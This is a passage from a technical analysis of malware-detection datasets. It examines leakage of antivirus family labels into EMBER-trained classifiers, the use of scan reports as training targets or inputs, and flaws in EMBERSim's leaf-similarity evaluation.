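H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Entropy is 1 if the group is half malicious and half benign, and 0 if all its files have the same label.

The 800,000 labelled EMBER files start with an entropy of 1. Suppose the conversion gives files without a family the code 0 and numbers the families from 1 upwards. The question "is the family code above 0.5?" then splits the files into two groups. The first has 388,567 files, all malicious, so its entropy is 0. The second has 411,433 files, of which 11,433 are malicious. There *p* is 2.8%, and the entropy is 0.183. Weighted by the size of the groups, the remaining entropy is

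(388,567 / 800,000) × 0 + (411,433 / 800,000) × 0.183 = 0.094.

Splitting on the family code gains 0.906 bits out of a possible 1. A very good static feature, true of perhaps 80% of malicious files and 20% of benign ones, would gain only 0.28 bits, so the algorithm would choose the family code first.

The code for a missing family may instead fall in the middle of the range, for example at 1,500. The tree then needs two splits to isolate it, the first at 1,500.5 and the second, on the files below that, at 1,499.5. If the tagged files divide evenly between higher and lower codes, the first split gains 0.30 bits, still slightly more than the hypothetical static feature, and the second brings the total to the same 0.906 bits.

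This works even though the codes are arbitrary and most families are tiny. Prasad and Chawla counted 3,226 distinct values in the field, 2,377 of which occur in fewer than ten files. The tree can separate the blank from all the families at once, so a family with a single file is as useful as one with thousands. A model that had to learn what each family means would have few examples of most of them.

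After the split, the static features can improve the predictions only slightly. All files in the tagged group have the same label, so further splits cannot improve the predictions there. In the other group, always guessing "benign" is already right for 97.2% of files. Together, the static features can remove at most the remaining 0.094 bits of uncertainty about the label, compared with a full bit without the family code. They can still help find the 11,433 untagged malicious files, but these affect only 1.4% of the overall accuracy.

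The benchmark uses gradient boosting to build 100 trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. This method ranks possible splits by a slightly different measure, which favours the same split at the start. Each tree makes only part of the correction, to avoid fitting the training data too closely, so later trees can benefit from using the same split again.

For example, suppose each tree makes a tenth of the correction and every file starts with a 50% estimated chance of being malicious. If the trees used only the family split, the estimate for a tagged file would rise to 55% after the first tree and about 82% after the tenth. The family code remains the most useful column until the errors become small, so one leaked field can shape many of the 100 trees.

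### Files without a scan report

According to Endgame's *Introducing Ember*, a detector like this is meant to identify malicious and benign files "that have not been seen yet". Such a file has no family name yet. Accordingly, the prediction function in the official code takes a trained model and the bytes of a program, but no family name.

A model trained on the flattened table needs a value in the family column even for a new file. The obvious choice is the code for a missing family, which benign files had during training. The one-column rule then classifies every new file as benign, and its recall falls from 97.1% to zero. On 1,000 new malicious files and 1,000 new benign ones, its accuracy would be 50%.

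Accuracy alone might not reveal the failure. If only one new file in a hundred is malicious, a rule that labels every file benign is right 99% of the time. Its accuracy would be slightly higher than on the benchmark, even though it would catch no malware.

A model that combines the family code with static features may still catch some new malware, because it has learned from the 11,433 malicious files without a family. But benign files outnumber malicious ones 35 to 1 among the training files without a family, so the model is strongly biased toward classifying such files as benign. The malicious files in this group are also unusual, because scanners rarely detect a file widely without agreeing on a name for it. What the model learns from them may therefore not apply to ordinary new malware. The remaining recall depends on the model and can be measured only by testing it with the family column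 left blank.

Even EMBER's split by date would not show the problem. Endgame put the newest files in the test set (November and December 2018 in the second edition), but their family names come from scans run before it assembled the dataset.

Waiting until a file has a family name does little to solve the problem. Prasad and Chawla note that the name is not always readily available in practice. *EMBER2024* includes 6,315 malicious files that no scanner on VirusTotal initially detected. AVClass can supply a family name only after at least two scanners have flagged the file, so a detector that relies on the name adds nothing to their verdicts.

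## Antivirus output as an extra training target or a declared input, 2011 to 2023

Leaving the antivirus fields out of a detector's inputs stops it from deriving the label from them, but also discards useful information. With a threshold of five detections, a file flagged by five scanners gets the same label as one flagged by 60, although the second is much more likely to be malicious. Researchers have used this information legitimately by training models to predict the antivirus output, and by building systems for files that already have scan reports and declaring those reports as input.

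### Predicting the detection count

In *ALOHA* (2019), Rudd, Ducau and colleagues at the security company Sophos trained a neural network to detect malicious Windows programs from static features. For each training file, they also had the verdicts and detection names of many antivirus vendors. They point out that a deployed model will often lack this data, which makes it hard to use as an input. So they used it as extra training targets that the network had to predict alongside the main label.

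The network condenses 1,024 numbers computed from the file to 512, which separate outputs use to make different predictions. The main output estimates the probability that the file is malicious. The fullest version has 21 more outputs, which predict how many vendors flag the file, what nine particular vendors decide, and which of 11 tags, such as "ransomware" or "adware", apply according to the detection names. After training, developers can delete the extra outputs, and the remaining detector needs only the file.

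Training adjusts the network to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. Rudd and colleagues combined the losses as

L = L_main + 0.1 × (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_K),

where K is the number of extra targets. The main loss for a file is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The vendor verdicts and tags use the same formula. For the detection count, the loss is

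μ − *y* log μ,

where *y* is the true count and μ is the network's prediction. It is smallest when μ equals *y*.

Suppose 30 vendors flag a file, and the network gives it a 90% chance of being malicious but predicts only 20 detections. Its main loss is −log 0.9, or 0.105. The count loss is 2.16 above its minimum, which adds 0.216 to the total after weighting. Training can therefore still reduce the total loss considerably by improving the predicted count, although the main prediction is nearly right. The outputs are computed from the same 512 numbers, so changing those numbers to improve the count also changes the input to the main output.

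Rudd and colleagues labelled a file benign if at most one vendor flagged it and malicious if at least five did. Using the number of vendors that flagged a file as an input would have ruined the experiment, because that number determines the label exactly.

They trained on 8.8 million files from one year and tested on 7.4 million that first appeared at least a month later. Averaged over five training runs, the detection rates were:

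| Extra targets | At a 0.001% false positive rate | At 0.1% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 86.4% | 96.5% |
| Detection count | 64.5% | 90.3% | 97.0% |
| Nine vendors' verdicts | 69.7% | 88.9% | 97.0% |
| Tags | 67.7% | 87.5% | 97.1% |
| All of these | 73.5% | 92.2% | 97.2% |

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the share of malware the network missed fell from 13.6% to 7.8%. The benefit was much smaller at higher false positive rates, where the ordinary network already did well.

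Any additional task limits how a network can fit its training data, and this alone might have improved the results. To test this, Rudd and colleagues tried extra targets that carried no new information: an effectively random bit computed from each file's hash, a copy of the main label, and a copy converted to −10 or 10. None of them improved detection, so the gain probably came from the content of the scan reports. Rudd and colleagues suggest that the count helps by restoring the degree of confidence that a threshold removes.

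However, the test labels came from the same kind of vendor count as the training labels. A network that learns to predict the count in detail gets better at predicting vendors' verdicts, including any mistakes they share. The network sees only the file, so the improvement does not depend on leaked inputs, but it measures agreement with antivirus vendors and might be smaller on files with independent labels.

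### The extra targets in SOREL-20M

Harang and Rudd (2020) released *SOREL-20M*, a public dataset suited to this method. It covers 19.7 million Windows programs collected between January 2017 and April 2019, with the same static features as EMBER's second edition. One database holds the features and another holds the labels, detection counts and tags, linked by file hash. Harang and Rudd describe the tags as additional targets. They also supply two trained detectors, a simplified version of the ALOHA network and a decision-tree model that predicts only the main label. The decision-tree model performs less well, which they think may be partly because it lacks the extra targets.

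Sophos AI's *Sophos-ReversingLabs (SOREL) 20 Million sample malware dataset* uses the detection count from each file's most recent scan, on the assumption that later scans are more accurate. This count may therefore be much higher than on the day the file appeared. Each of the 11 tag columns counts the words in the file's detection names that relate to that tag.

The method for deriving the tags comes from *Automatic Malware Description via Attribute Tagging and Similarity Embedding* (Ducau, Rudd and colleagues, 2019). Ducau and colleagues split the detection names of ten vendors into words, used rules written by malware analysts to link the words to tags, and extended those rules with statistics on which words occur together. For one file, names containing "Virlock" and "PolyRansom", among others, produced the tags "ransomware", "packed" and "file-infector". They then trained a network to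 predict the tags from static features, and it found more than 95% of the tags at a false positive rate of 1% per tag. Here too, the detection names are needed only for training.

The separate databases make an accidental leak less likely than in EMBER, where the family name is in the same record as the features. But a researcher could still join the two databases by hash and treat every column except the label as a feature. The model would then receive a detection count and 11 tags derived from detection names. Sophos combined several sources, some internal, to produce the main label, so the count may not reproduce the label exactly, but it would probably predict it for most samples.

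### Scan reports as the declared input

Some systems work only on files that scanners have already examined. *FORECAST* (Neugschwandtner, Milani Comparetti and colleagues, 2011) used antivirus output to help decide which malware to run in a sandbox, because the team's own sandbox had to turn away tens of thousands of samples a day. A classifier predicted which of 1,303 groups a sample's behaviour would fall into, so that operators could run the samples likely to reveal the most. Its inputs included detection names from 39 scanners on VirusTotal, the file's structure and the machine that submitted it.

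On 449,486 samples, the classifier chose the right group 68% of the time with all inputs, 52% with the detection names alone and 65% without them. The names were the most informative single type of input, but the other inputs contained much of the same information. Neugschwandtner and colleagues defined the groups by running the files, so the classifier could not score well just by repeating a scanner's verdict.

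*Needles in a Haystack*, by Graziano, Canali and colleagues (2015), is the only paper in the survey by Zhu and colleagues that used VirusTotal's detection rate as an input. Graziano's team looked for malware authors testing unfinished programs in a public sandbox. They grouped similar submissions and described each group by 48 attributes, including the average, lowest and highest detection rates of its files. An expert labelled 157 groups by hand, so the target did not come from VirusTotal.

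The detection rate would not have been available to a working system when a file arrived. Graziano and colleagues wanted an early warning system, and they kept only files that VirusTotal had not seen before the sandbox received them. But they fetched the VirusTotal results months or even years later. In this case it made no difference, because the VirusTotal attributes did not improve accuracy and the researchers removed them.

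*AVScan2Vec* (Joyce, Patel and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough attempt to use scan reports as an input. Its model converts a whole report into 768 numbers, so software can compare malicious files without opening them. For each of 89 antivirus products, the model receives up to five words of the detection name, or a marker showing that the product found the file harmless or gave no verdict.

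They first trained it on 33.4 million VirusTotal reports with parts hidden. It learned to restore missing words with 91% accuracy and one product's entire result with 84% accuracy. They then trained it to place the reports of files with very similar contents close together, using 10 million pairs of such files.

Joyce and colleagues compared these numbers with EMBER's static features as inputs to several classifiers. For family naming, they used 2,962 files from 323 families in MOTIF, the collection with expert labels. The accuracies were:

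| Classifier | AVScan2Vec | EMBER features | EMBER features, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 80.49% | 23.22% | 74.41% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 71.47% | 73.40% | 70.05% |
| Nearest neighbour | 65.43% | 42.61% | 58.95% |

The raw EMBER features have very different scales. This has little effect on decision trees but a large effect on neural networks and distance measures, so the normalised version is the fairer comparison for those methods. The best result with scan reports was about six points higher than the best with static features, although static features did better with tree-based classifiers.

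The AVScan2Vec paper also reports results for behaviour tagging on 110,000 malicious files from SOREL-20M. A neural network using AVScan2Vec features had ROC AUCs of 0.973 to 0.990 across the 11 tags, compared with 0.959 to 0.987 using normalised EMBER features. In a second test, the ten nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 files were retrieved from the other 100,000. The neighbours found with AVScan2Vec matched the original file best for nine of the 11 tags. For ransomware, the F1 score was 0.922, compared with 0.891 for normalised EMBER features.

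Scan reports are also much smaller than programs. Converting 7.3 million reports took just over six hours on one graphics processor, while Joyce and colleagues estimated that extracting EMBER features from the files would take 161 hours on 72 processor cores. The six hours do not include the scanning that produced the reports.

### How independent the evaluation labels were

Joyce and colleagues wanted to avoid labels derived from antivirus output because the model's input also came from antivirus output. MOTIF largely avoids such labels, since its family names come from published expert analyses. The separation is incomplete because MOTIF's list of equivalent family names draws partly on antivirus signatures, and a vendor may rename its detection after reading a published analysis.

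The SOREL-20M tags do not meet the condition. Joyce and colleagues describe them as the product of static rules and internal information, but Sophos AI states that they come from counting words in detection names. Ducau and colleagues did not identify their ten vendors, so nobody outside Sophos can check how many are among the 89 products in AVScan2Vec, though some overlap is very likely.

Removing the ten vendors from the input would not fully solve the problem. AVScan2Vec can usually predict one product's result from the others, partly because several products use BitDefender's scanning engine. The behaviour and neighbour tests therefore measure, at least in part, how well detection names predict tags made from detection names. The static features contain no detection names and still scored nearly as well, so the overlap could account for AVScan2Vec's whole lead on these tests. The family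 test is better evidence that scan reports are useful, though it is based on fewer than 3,000 files.

All these tests used only malicious files. In a collection that also contained benign files, the input would show how many products had flagged each file, and counting them would recover a threshold label. Joyce and colleagues did not test this, and they caution that scan data work less well on mixed collections. They trained the model only on reports with at least two detections.

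### Two questions about an input

To tell legitimate use from leakage, an evaluator can ask two questions about each antivirus-derived input:

1. Will the value exist when the model makes its prediction?
2. Did someone compute the target from it?

Antivirus output is a legitimate input if the model will receive the same value in use and the training target comes from a different source. A detection count from a scan six months later does not qualify if the model must decide on the first day. A target computed from one group of scanners is also not independent of an input from a second group that mostly repeats the first group's verdicts.

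These questions apply only to inputs. ALOHA uses the detection count as an extra training target, so the count is not needed at prediction time, and it helps because it is closely related to the main label.

| Task | Will the scan report exist? | Does the target come from it? |
|---|---|---|
| Triage of files already scanned | Yes | No for sandbox behaviour, yes for a threshold label |
| Detection of new files | No | Yes for a threshold label |
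| Family naming of known malware | Yes | No for expert names, yes for AVClass names |
| Similarity search over an archive | Yes for archived files | No for expert labels, yes for labels or tags from scans |

FORECAST shows legitimate triage, provided that the detection names are available when a sample joins the queue.

A scan report fails on both counts for new files, as the one-column rule for EMBER illustrates. Developers can still use the reports as extra training targets, as in ALOHA.

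Results for family naming depend on who supplied the reference names. In their work on MOTIF, Joyce and colleagues warned that researchers often build family classifiers on antivirus signatures or train them on antivirus labels, which can bias the evaluation. Expert names let researchers test whether a model corrects the scanners' mistakes. The neural network using AVScan2Vec matched far more of the expert names in MOTIF than AVClass or a majority vote of antivirus products. However, it had trained on other files with expert names, and its test left out families with only one file. The results are therefore not strictly comparable, but they suggest a model can learn how vendors' names correspond to experts' names.

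Scan reports are well suited to searching an archive of known malware, because every stored file can have one and an analyst mainly wants to find related files quickly. The query file needs a report too. If no scanner has flagged it, it has no detection names to compare, and the search has to rely on features of the file itself.

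## EMBERSim and near-perfect neighbourhood consistency, 2023

An analyst who finds a suspicious program often wants to know which known files resemble it. An ordinary hash cannot show this, because changing a single bit of a file completely changes its hash. AVScan2Vec compares files by their scan reports, which a new file does not have. Corlătescu and colleagues at the security company CrowdStrike based EMBERSim on the files' static features instead.

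EMBERSim's similarity search is meant to cover benign files as well as malware. Most files that a security company processes are harmless, and a close match with a known harmless program could help show that a new file is harmless too. Earlier similarity studies had mostly tested only malicious or only benign files, and usually fewer than 10,000. EMBERSim uses the 2018 edition of EMBER, and its public release lists the 100 most similar files for each of 400,000 queries.

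### Leaf similarity

EMBERSim's similarity measure comes from a malware detector made of decision trees. Two files count as similar if they reach the same leaf in many of the trees. For files *a* and *b* and an ensemble of *T* trees,

leaf similarity(*a*, *b*) = (number of trees in which *a* and *b* reach the same leaf) / *T*.

Suppose a small detector has five trees, and three files reach these leaves:

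| Tree | File A | File B | File C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 31 | 31 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 15 | 8 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 3 |

A and B share a leaf in four of the five trees, so their similarity is 0.8. A and C share two leaves (0.4), and B and C share one (0.2). The leaf numbers are names, so leaf 8 is no closer to leaf 9 than to leaf 31.

The formula is much older than EMBERSim. Rhodes, Cutler and Moon (2022) trace it to Leo Breiman in *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities*. Breiman defined it for random forests, where each tree is trained separately on a random sample of the data. Corlătescu and colleagues found no earlier use of it to compare program files.

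Corlătescu and colleagues applied the method to gradient boosting, using the XGBoost library to train a model to separate malicious from benign files on EMBER's 600,000 labelled training files. The model had 2,048 trees, each up to 17 splits deep, so a tree could have up to 131,072 leaves. Its ROC AUC on the 200,000 test files was 0.9966. In its own account, CrowdStrike says they trained the model on "the original features released alongside the EMBER dataset", although Prasad and Chawla later claimed that training relied on the AVClass field.

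Leaf similarity gives the 2,000th tree as much weight as the first, although later trees in a boosted ensemble mostly correct errors left by earlier ones. In *Revisiting Forest Proximities via Sparse Leaf-Incidence Kernels*, Aumon, Wolf and colleagues (2026) report that other researchers have proposed weighting each tree separately in boosted models. EMBERSim does not use such weights.

### Label homogeneity at K

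In their first evaluation, Corlătescu and colleagues checked whether similar files had the same label. For each test file, or query, they retrieved the K most similar files and counted how many shared the query's malicious or benign label. This count is the label homogeneity at K. If nine of a malicious query's ten nearest neighbours are malicious, its label homogeneity at 10 is nine. The researchers then averaged the counts over all queries. A perfect average is K, and neighbours drawn at random from a collection with equal numbers of malicious and benign files would average K/2.

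For comparison, they ran the same test with ssdeep, a fuzzy hash. Fuzzy hashes condense a file's contents into a short code that changes only a little when the file does. Pagani, Dell'Amico and Balzarotti, in *Beyond Precision and Recall*, call ssdeep the de facto standard for sharing information about known malware. The average numbers of neighbours with the same label were:

| K | Leaf similarity, benign queries | Leaf similarity, malicious queries | Leaf similarity, all | ssdeep, all |
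|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 9.68 | 9.80 | 9.74 | 5.43 |
| 50 | 47.10 | 48.40 | 47.75 | 22.45 |
| 100 | 92.80 | 96.28 | 94.53 | 40.42 |

The ssdeep score at K = 100 is below the 50 that random neighbours would give, probably because many files have fewer than 100 ssdeep neighbours. Corlătescu and colleagues counted a neighbour only if its ssdeep similarity to the query was above zero. If ssdeep finds 20 neighbours and all have the right label, it scores 20 out of 100, the same as a method that returns 20 right answers and 80 wrong ones. The comparison therefore shows that ssdeep finds fewer matches, but not how often those matches are wrong.

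The results for leaf similarity also vary considerably between queries. At K = 100, the mean score was 94.53 and the standard deviation was 14.79, which is large given that scores cannot exceed 100. These figures would fit, for example, a test set in which 88% of queries have 100 neighbours with the same label and the other 12% have only about 54. Analysts are most likely to need help with files in the second group, for which a neighbour's label would be little better than chance.

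### A similarity measure learned from labels

Leaf similarity would group files by label even if no input came from a scanner. The trees learn splits that separate malicious from benign files, so files with the same label tend to end up in the same leaves. Aumon and colleagues write that such measures emphasise "task-relevant structure rather than label-free geometry". Two files can share a leaf even if they differ greatly in features that do not help with the task.

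In an extreme case, every tree would have a single split that separates the two classes perfectly. Any two malicious files would then have a similarity of 1, and a malicious and a benign file would have a similarity of 0. Label homogeneity would be perfect at every K up to the size of the smaller class. But the search would be useless to an analyst, because two versions of the same ransomware would get the same similarity score as ransomware and a password stealer.

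Real trees have many more leaves and make finer distinctions, but the labels still determine which ones. Rhodes and colleagues describe a strong form of this effect in random forests. Developers usually let these trees grow until each leaf holds training files of only one class. Two training files with different labels then cannot share a leaf in any tree that learned from both, which exaggerates the separation between the classes. EMBERSim's boosted trees stop at a fixed depth, and their leaves may hold files of both classes, so the effect is probably weaker.

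Corlătescu and colleagues argue that the queries are free of bias because the classifier did not see the test files in training. This means the trees could not have memorised the queries' labels, but three-quarters of the labelled files available to search were training files, which the trees had already arranged by label. The classifier recognises a new malicious file because the file falls into leaves with mostly malicious training files, and those files then become its neighbours. High label homogeneity therefore results largely from accurate classification, which the ROC AUC had already shown. In their appendix, Corlătescu and colleagues call the test partly a "sanity check", and it serves that purpose well because a low score would have revealed a fault in the method.

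### Why the same label does not mean related code

Malicious and benign are very broad classes, and similarity between programs usually means something narrower. *Efficient Malware Analysis Using Metric Embeddings* (Rudd, Krisiloff and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the cleanest definition is that two programs come from the same source code or share much of it. This definition is useful to analysts, because recognising code from known malware can save them a lot of work, but it is hard to test because the source code of most malware is unavailable.

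By this definition, a good similarity measure should sometimes put a malicious file next to a benign one. For example, an attacker may add a few malicious functions to a legitimate installer. The modified file's closest relative is the original installer, but label homogeneity would count that match as an error. A measure that ignored the shared code and returned unrelated malware would score higher.

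Rudd and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained a neural network to measure similarity. They used an open-source tool called CAPA to list what each program can do, such as write to a file or encode data, and treated programs with overlapping abilities as similar. This produced on the order of 100,000 groups, and a group could contain both malicious and benign programs. They split each mixed group by label before training, so their measure also depended partly on labels, but the abilities gave it far more detail than the two labels alone could.

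Very similar contents do not prove that two malicious files have a common origin. In *Family Ties*, Vitale, van Liebergen and colleagues grouped 79,993 malicious Windows files by 11 kinds of static similarity and looked for groups that mixed several families. For ssdeep and another fuzzy hash, up to 45% of the mixed groups could be due to tools such as packers and installers, which add the same code to unrelated programs. Mixed groups were fairly rare, since ssdeep's precision was between 94% and 97%. This supports the view that ssdeep's low score in EMBERSim came more from missed matches than from wrong ones. However, most of the family labels came from AVClass, and Vitale and colleagues found that some apparent errors were mistakes in the labels.

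EMBERSim's second evaluation comes closer to testing for common origin, because it compares family tags. Corlătescu and colleagues ranked each malicious file's family tags by how many scanners supported them. In one of their examples, "swisyn" received five votes and "reconyc" two, so they scored 5/7 (0.71) and 2/7 (0.29). They then added tags that often occur alongside the existing ones. If 95% of the files tagged "reconyc" also carried a third family tag, that tag would score 0.29 × 0.95, or 0.27, and rank third.

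The strictest way to compare two files is exact match, which gives 1 if their ranked lists are identical and 0 otherwise. A second score divides the number of tags the files share by the number that appear in either list. The lists "swisyn, reconyc" and "reconyc, swisyn" would score 0 on exact match but 1 on shared tags. (A third score gives partial credit for lists in a different order.)

For malicious test files, 96.28% of the 100 nearest neighbours were malicious, but only 64.1% had exactly the same family ranking as the query. The more lenient measure of shared tags averaged 0.759. For half of the malicious queries, at least 77 of the 100 neighbours had exactly the same family ranking, but for a tenth of them, five or fewer did.

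These results show that leaf similarity captures more than the malicious or benign label. The dataset has 1,219 family tags, and the one-question trees in the extreme case could not separate any of them. Files from one family often have nearly the same headers, imports and strings, so they follow the same paths through most trees even though the training never rewarded this. But about a third of the neighbours belong to a different family or have a different ranking of tags, and label homogeneity does not measure these differences.

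### Files that may have matched themselves

The perfect score at K = 1 needs a different explanation. Its standard deviation was zero, so the nearest neighbour had the right label for practically every query. If the researchers rounded the standard deviation to two decimal places, as they did elsewhere in the table, at most about five of the 200,000 test files had a nearest neighbour with the wrong label. This is hard to reconcile with the classifier, which separated the two classes very well but not perfectly.

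The likely reason is that the search found the query itself. Corlătescu and colleagues define the collection for this test as the training and test sets combined, so it included every query. A file reaches the same leaf as itself in every tree, which gives it the highest possible similarity of 1. *Nearest Neighbors*, a documentation page for the Python library scikit-learn, shows the same effect in a set of six points, where a search of the set for each point's nearest neighbour returns the point itself. Researchers have to remove the query from the results to avoid this.

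The family tags offer a way to check this explanation, because Corlătescu and colleagues also ran a search in which self-matches were impossible. In that search, the 200,000 unlabelled files were the queries, and the collection contained only the training set. The rates of exact family agreement for malicious queries were:

| Neighbours | Test files searching training and test sets | Unlabelled files searching the training set |
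|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 0.960 | 0.717 |
| Nearest 10 | 0.730 | 0.681 |
| Nearest 100 | 0.641 | 0.612 |
| Second to tenth (calculated) | 0.704 | 0.677 |

The last row follows from the first two. For the test files, the ten nearest neighbours have a total score of 7.30. The first contributes 0.960, so the other nine average 0.704. Agreement falls by 26 points after the first neighbour, compared with four points for the unlabelled files. Without the first neighbour, the two searches give similar results, as they would if the first neighbour of a test file was usually the file itself.

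Corlătescu and colleagues expected the search with test files to be the harder of the two, because these files are newer than any the classifier was trained on. The much better result for test files at K = 1 is therefore surprising unless self-matches contributed to it.

A smaller experiment in the appendix supports the same interpretation. It used another XGBoost model, trained on a version of DREBIN, a collection of Android apps with 123,453 benign and 5,560 malicious files. This model was less accurate, with a ROC AUC of 0.95, but label homogeneity at K = 1 was again perfect with zero spread. At K = 10, malicious apps had an average of 8.95 neighbours with the same label. Since the first neighbour always matched, only 88% of the other nine did on average. Such a sudden drop from perfect agreement would be strange if the first neighbour were a different app rather than the query app itself.

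These scores depend partly on class balance. On DREBIN, overall label homogeneity at K = 100 was 98.30, but about 96% of the apps are benign, so random neighbours would score about 92. For malicious apps alone, the score was 71.21, compared with about 4 for random neighbours.

Self-matching remains an inference, and some of the evidence is ambiguous because two other differences could raise agreement for the test files without any self-matches. EMBER's malicious test files were widely detected, while its unlabelled files seem to come from all levels of detection, so scanners may agree less on the names of the unlabelled ones. Test files could also match other files from the same two months, including close variants of the same malware, while unlabelled files could not match anything from the test set. However, both differences would probably affect the second to tenth neighbours as well.

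CrowdStrike's descriptions of the search are also inconsistent. In one place, Corlătescu and colleagues say the collection ended in October 2018, before the first test file, which would have made self-matches impossible. Elsewhere they say they searched the whole dataset, and the instructions for their code list a search of "test vs train + test". The instructions describe the output as the "most similar other" hashes, which could mean that the program leaves out the query, but they list no step that removes it.

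Exact family agreement at K = 1 was 0.960, but it should have been 1 if every file had matched itself. Ties may explain the difference. Two nearly identical files can reach the same leaf in all 2,048 trees, so a query can have a similarity of 1 with both itself and its near-copy. The order of the data may then decide which comes first, as it can in scikit-learn when neighbours are at equal distances. The near-copy would usually have the same malicious or benign label but might have a slightly different list of family tags. The more lenient score of 0.982 at K = 1 fits this explanation. Anyone with the published search results could settle the question by checking whether each query's hash appears in its own list of neighbours.

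Self-matches would make the score at K = 1 meaningless but hardly change the others. Removing one certain match from each list gives:

- at K = 10, (9.74 − 1) / 9 = 97.1% instead of 97.4%
- at K = 50, (47.75 − 1) / 49 = 95.4% instead of 95.5%
- at K = 100, (94.53 − 1) / 99 = 94.5%, the same after rounding

The high label homogeneity at K = 100 therefore needs another explanation, at least part of which is how the trees learned from labels.

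Even if each query were removed from its own results, the other test files would remain in the collection, with labels and tags from later scans. An analyst searching in November 2018 could have found a similar file from the same week, but that file's family name might not have existed yet. The results for test files may therefore be somewhat better than an analyst could have obtained at the time, for much the same reason as in the experiment by Miller and colleagues.

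### Missing tags as evidence that a file is benign

The family evaluation also has to score benign files, which mostly have no family tags. Corlătescu and colleagues treat any file without tags as benign. A pair scores 1 if neither the query nor its neighbour has tags, and 0 if only one does. The evaluation compares the tag lists only if both files have tags.

A calculator and a printer driver would count as a perfect match because no scanner had given either a family name. The score for a benign query measures how many of its neighbours lack tags, which is almost the same as counting how many are benign. In the published results for benign test files, exact agreement was 0.967 at K = 10 and 0.933 at K = 100, close to the label homogeneity of 96.8% and 92.8%. The second evaluation therefore adds almost nothing to the first for benign files, even though better coverage of these files was one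 of EMBERSim's main aims.

The rule can also give the wrong answer for malware. If the query is a malicious file without tags, an unrelated benign program scores 1 and a tagged variant of the same malware scores 0. Such files are too rare to affect the averages much.

The rule matters more for the unlabelled files, because they have no malicious or benign label. Corlătescu and colleagues treated these queries as malicious if they had tags and benign if they did not. The evaluation would therefore count a harmless file as malware if a scanner wrongly gave it a family name, and would count malware that scanners had missed as benign. Corlătescu and colleagues list the rule among their assumptions and acknowledge that scanner verdicts can be noisy.

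The tags serve as reference answers and the classifier does not receive them, so using them this way is not target leakage. But the tags and the training labels both come from VirusTotal. The classifier learns to separate widely detected files from undetected ones, and the evaluation then scores it higher for keeping files with detection names apart from files without them.

This overlap would make a real leak hard to notice. If a researcher added EMBER's original family field to the classifier's inputs, label homogeneity would rise. Agreement on tags would probably rise too, because files with the original family name nearly always have new tags. Both scores would improve, even if the search had become no better at finding related programs.

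## The controlled comparison of February 2026

In February 2026, Prasad and Chawla trained the same kind of malware classifier twice, once with EMBER's family field among its inputs and once without it. They used each model to search for similar files and measured label homogeneity by counting how many of a file's 100 nearest neighbours had the same label as the file. The average was 71.69 without the field and 98.04 with it.

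### Two models and one extra column

Prasad and Chawla took the 800,000 labelled files in EMBER's 2018 edition and flattened each record into a row of numbers. They divided the files at random into training and test sets with the same proportions of malicious and benign files. They rescaled every column using statistics from the training files only, so that the rescaling could not pass information about the test files to the model.

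The researchers trained an XGBoost model with 100 trees to separate malicious from benign files. They tried several combinations of settings, such as tree depth, and kept the one that did best in cross-validation. For the similarity search, they recorded the leaf that each file reached in each tree, which gave each file a list of 100 leaf numbers. They then counted same-label neighbours as Corlătescu and colleagues had done for EMBERSim.

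These are the averages for the models without and with the family field, with standard deviations in brackets:

| K | Benign queries, without | Benign queries, with | Malicious queries, without | Malicious queries, with | All queries, without | All queries, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 (0.31) | 0.99 (0.11) | 0.89 (0.31) | 0.98 (0.13) | 0.89 (0.31) | 0.99 (0.12) |
| 10 | 8.40 (2.30) | 9.86 (0.41) | 8.06 (2.68) | 9.78 (1.41) | 8.24 (2.49) | 9.82 (1.01) |
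| 50 | 39.55 (10.71) | 49.21 (1.20) | 36.22 (12.85) | 48.86 (7.29) | 38.01 (11.87) | 49.05 (5.06) |
| 100 | 75.06 (20.10) | 98.33 (1.83) | 67.78 (24.25) | 97.70 (14.70) | 71.69 (22.42) | 98.04 (10.12) |

At K = 100, the field cut the average number of neighbours with the wrong label from 28.3 to 2.0. Random variation in the choice of queries cannot explain a gap this large, because even with only 1,000 queries, the standard error of the 28.3 would be about 0.7.

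Prasad and Chawla do not say whether the two models had identical settings. If they tuned each model's settings separately, that could explain a small part of the difference.

They think this "very likely" happens because the family name is a strong and often direct sign that a file is malicious, which creates "a form of supervision shortcut". They did not test this explanation further, but the published figures allow a fairly strict test.

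### What the field does to the leaves

If a missing family has the lowest code, a tree's first split will probably put every file with a family name on one side. All of these files are malicious, so they share a single leaf.

The same thing can happen in the next tree. Files that shared a leaf have received the same correction, so they still have the same error, and another split on the family field puts them together again. If all 100 trees did this, any two files with family names would reach the same leaf in every tree. The search would then pick 100 neighbours effectively at random from hundreds of thousands of equally similar files. Every neighbour would have the right label, but the search could not distinguish between malware families.

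Real trees are unlikely to be quite this extreme. Prasad and Chawla did not measure whether neighbours came from the same family when the field was an input, so the loss of detail remains a prediction. But the extreme case gives exact numbers to compare with their results.

### A calculation from one bit

Whether a file's family field is filled or blank is one bit of information. Suppose the search uses only this bit and draws each file's neighbours at random from the files with the same status. The calculation below is not in the paper, but it needs only the counts that Corlătescu and colleagues published for the original field, which is filled for 388,567 of the 400,000 malicious files and none of the 400,000 benign ones.

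For a benign query, the neighbours come from the files without a family name. There are 411,433 of these, made up of 400,000 benign files and 11,433 malicious ones. The benign share is

400,000 / 411,433 = 0.972,

so the query has an average of 97.2 benign files among its 100 neighbours. Random draws would make this number vary between queries, with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.972 × 0.028) = 1.6.

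Malicious queries come in two kinds. The 97.14% with a family name have only malicious neighbours and score 100. The other 2.86% draw their neighbours from the files without a name, where only 2.8 in 100 are malicious. Their average score is

0.9714 × 100 + 0.0286 × 2.8 = 97.2.

The average is the same as for benign queries because the two classes are the same size. The spread is much larger, since the two kinds of query score about 97.2 points apart:

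√(0.9714 × 0.0286) × 97.2 = 16.2.

The same steps work for any K:

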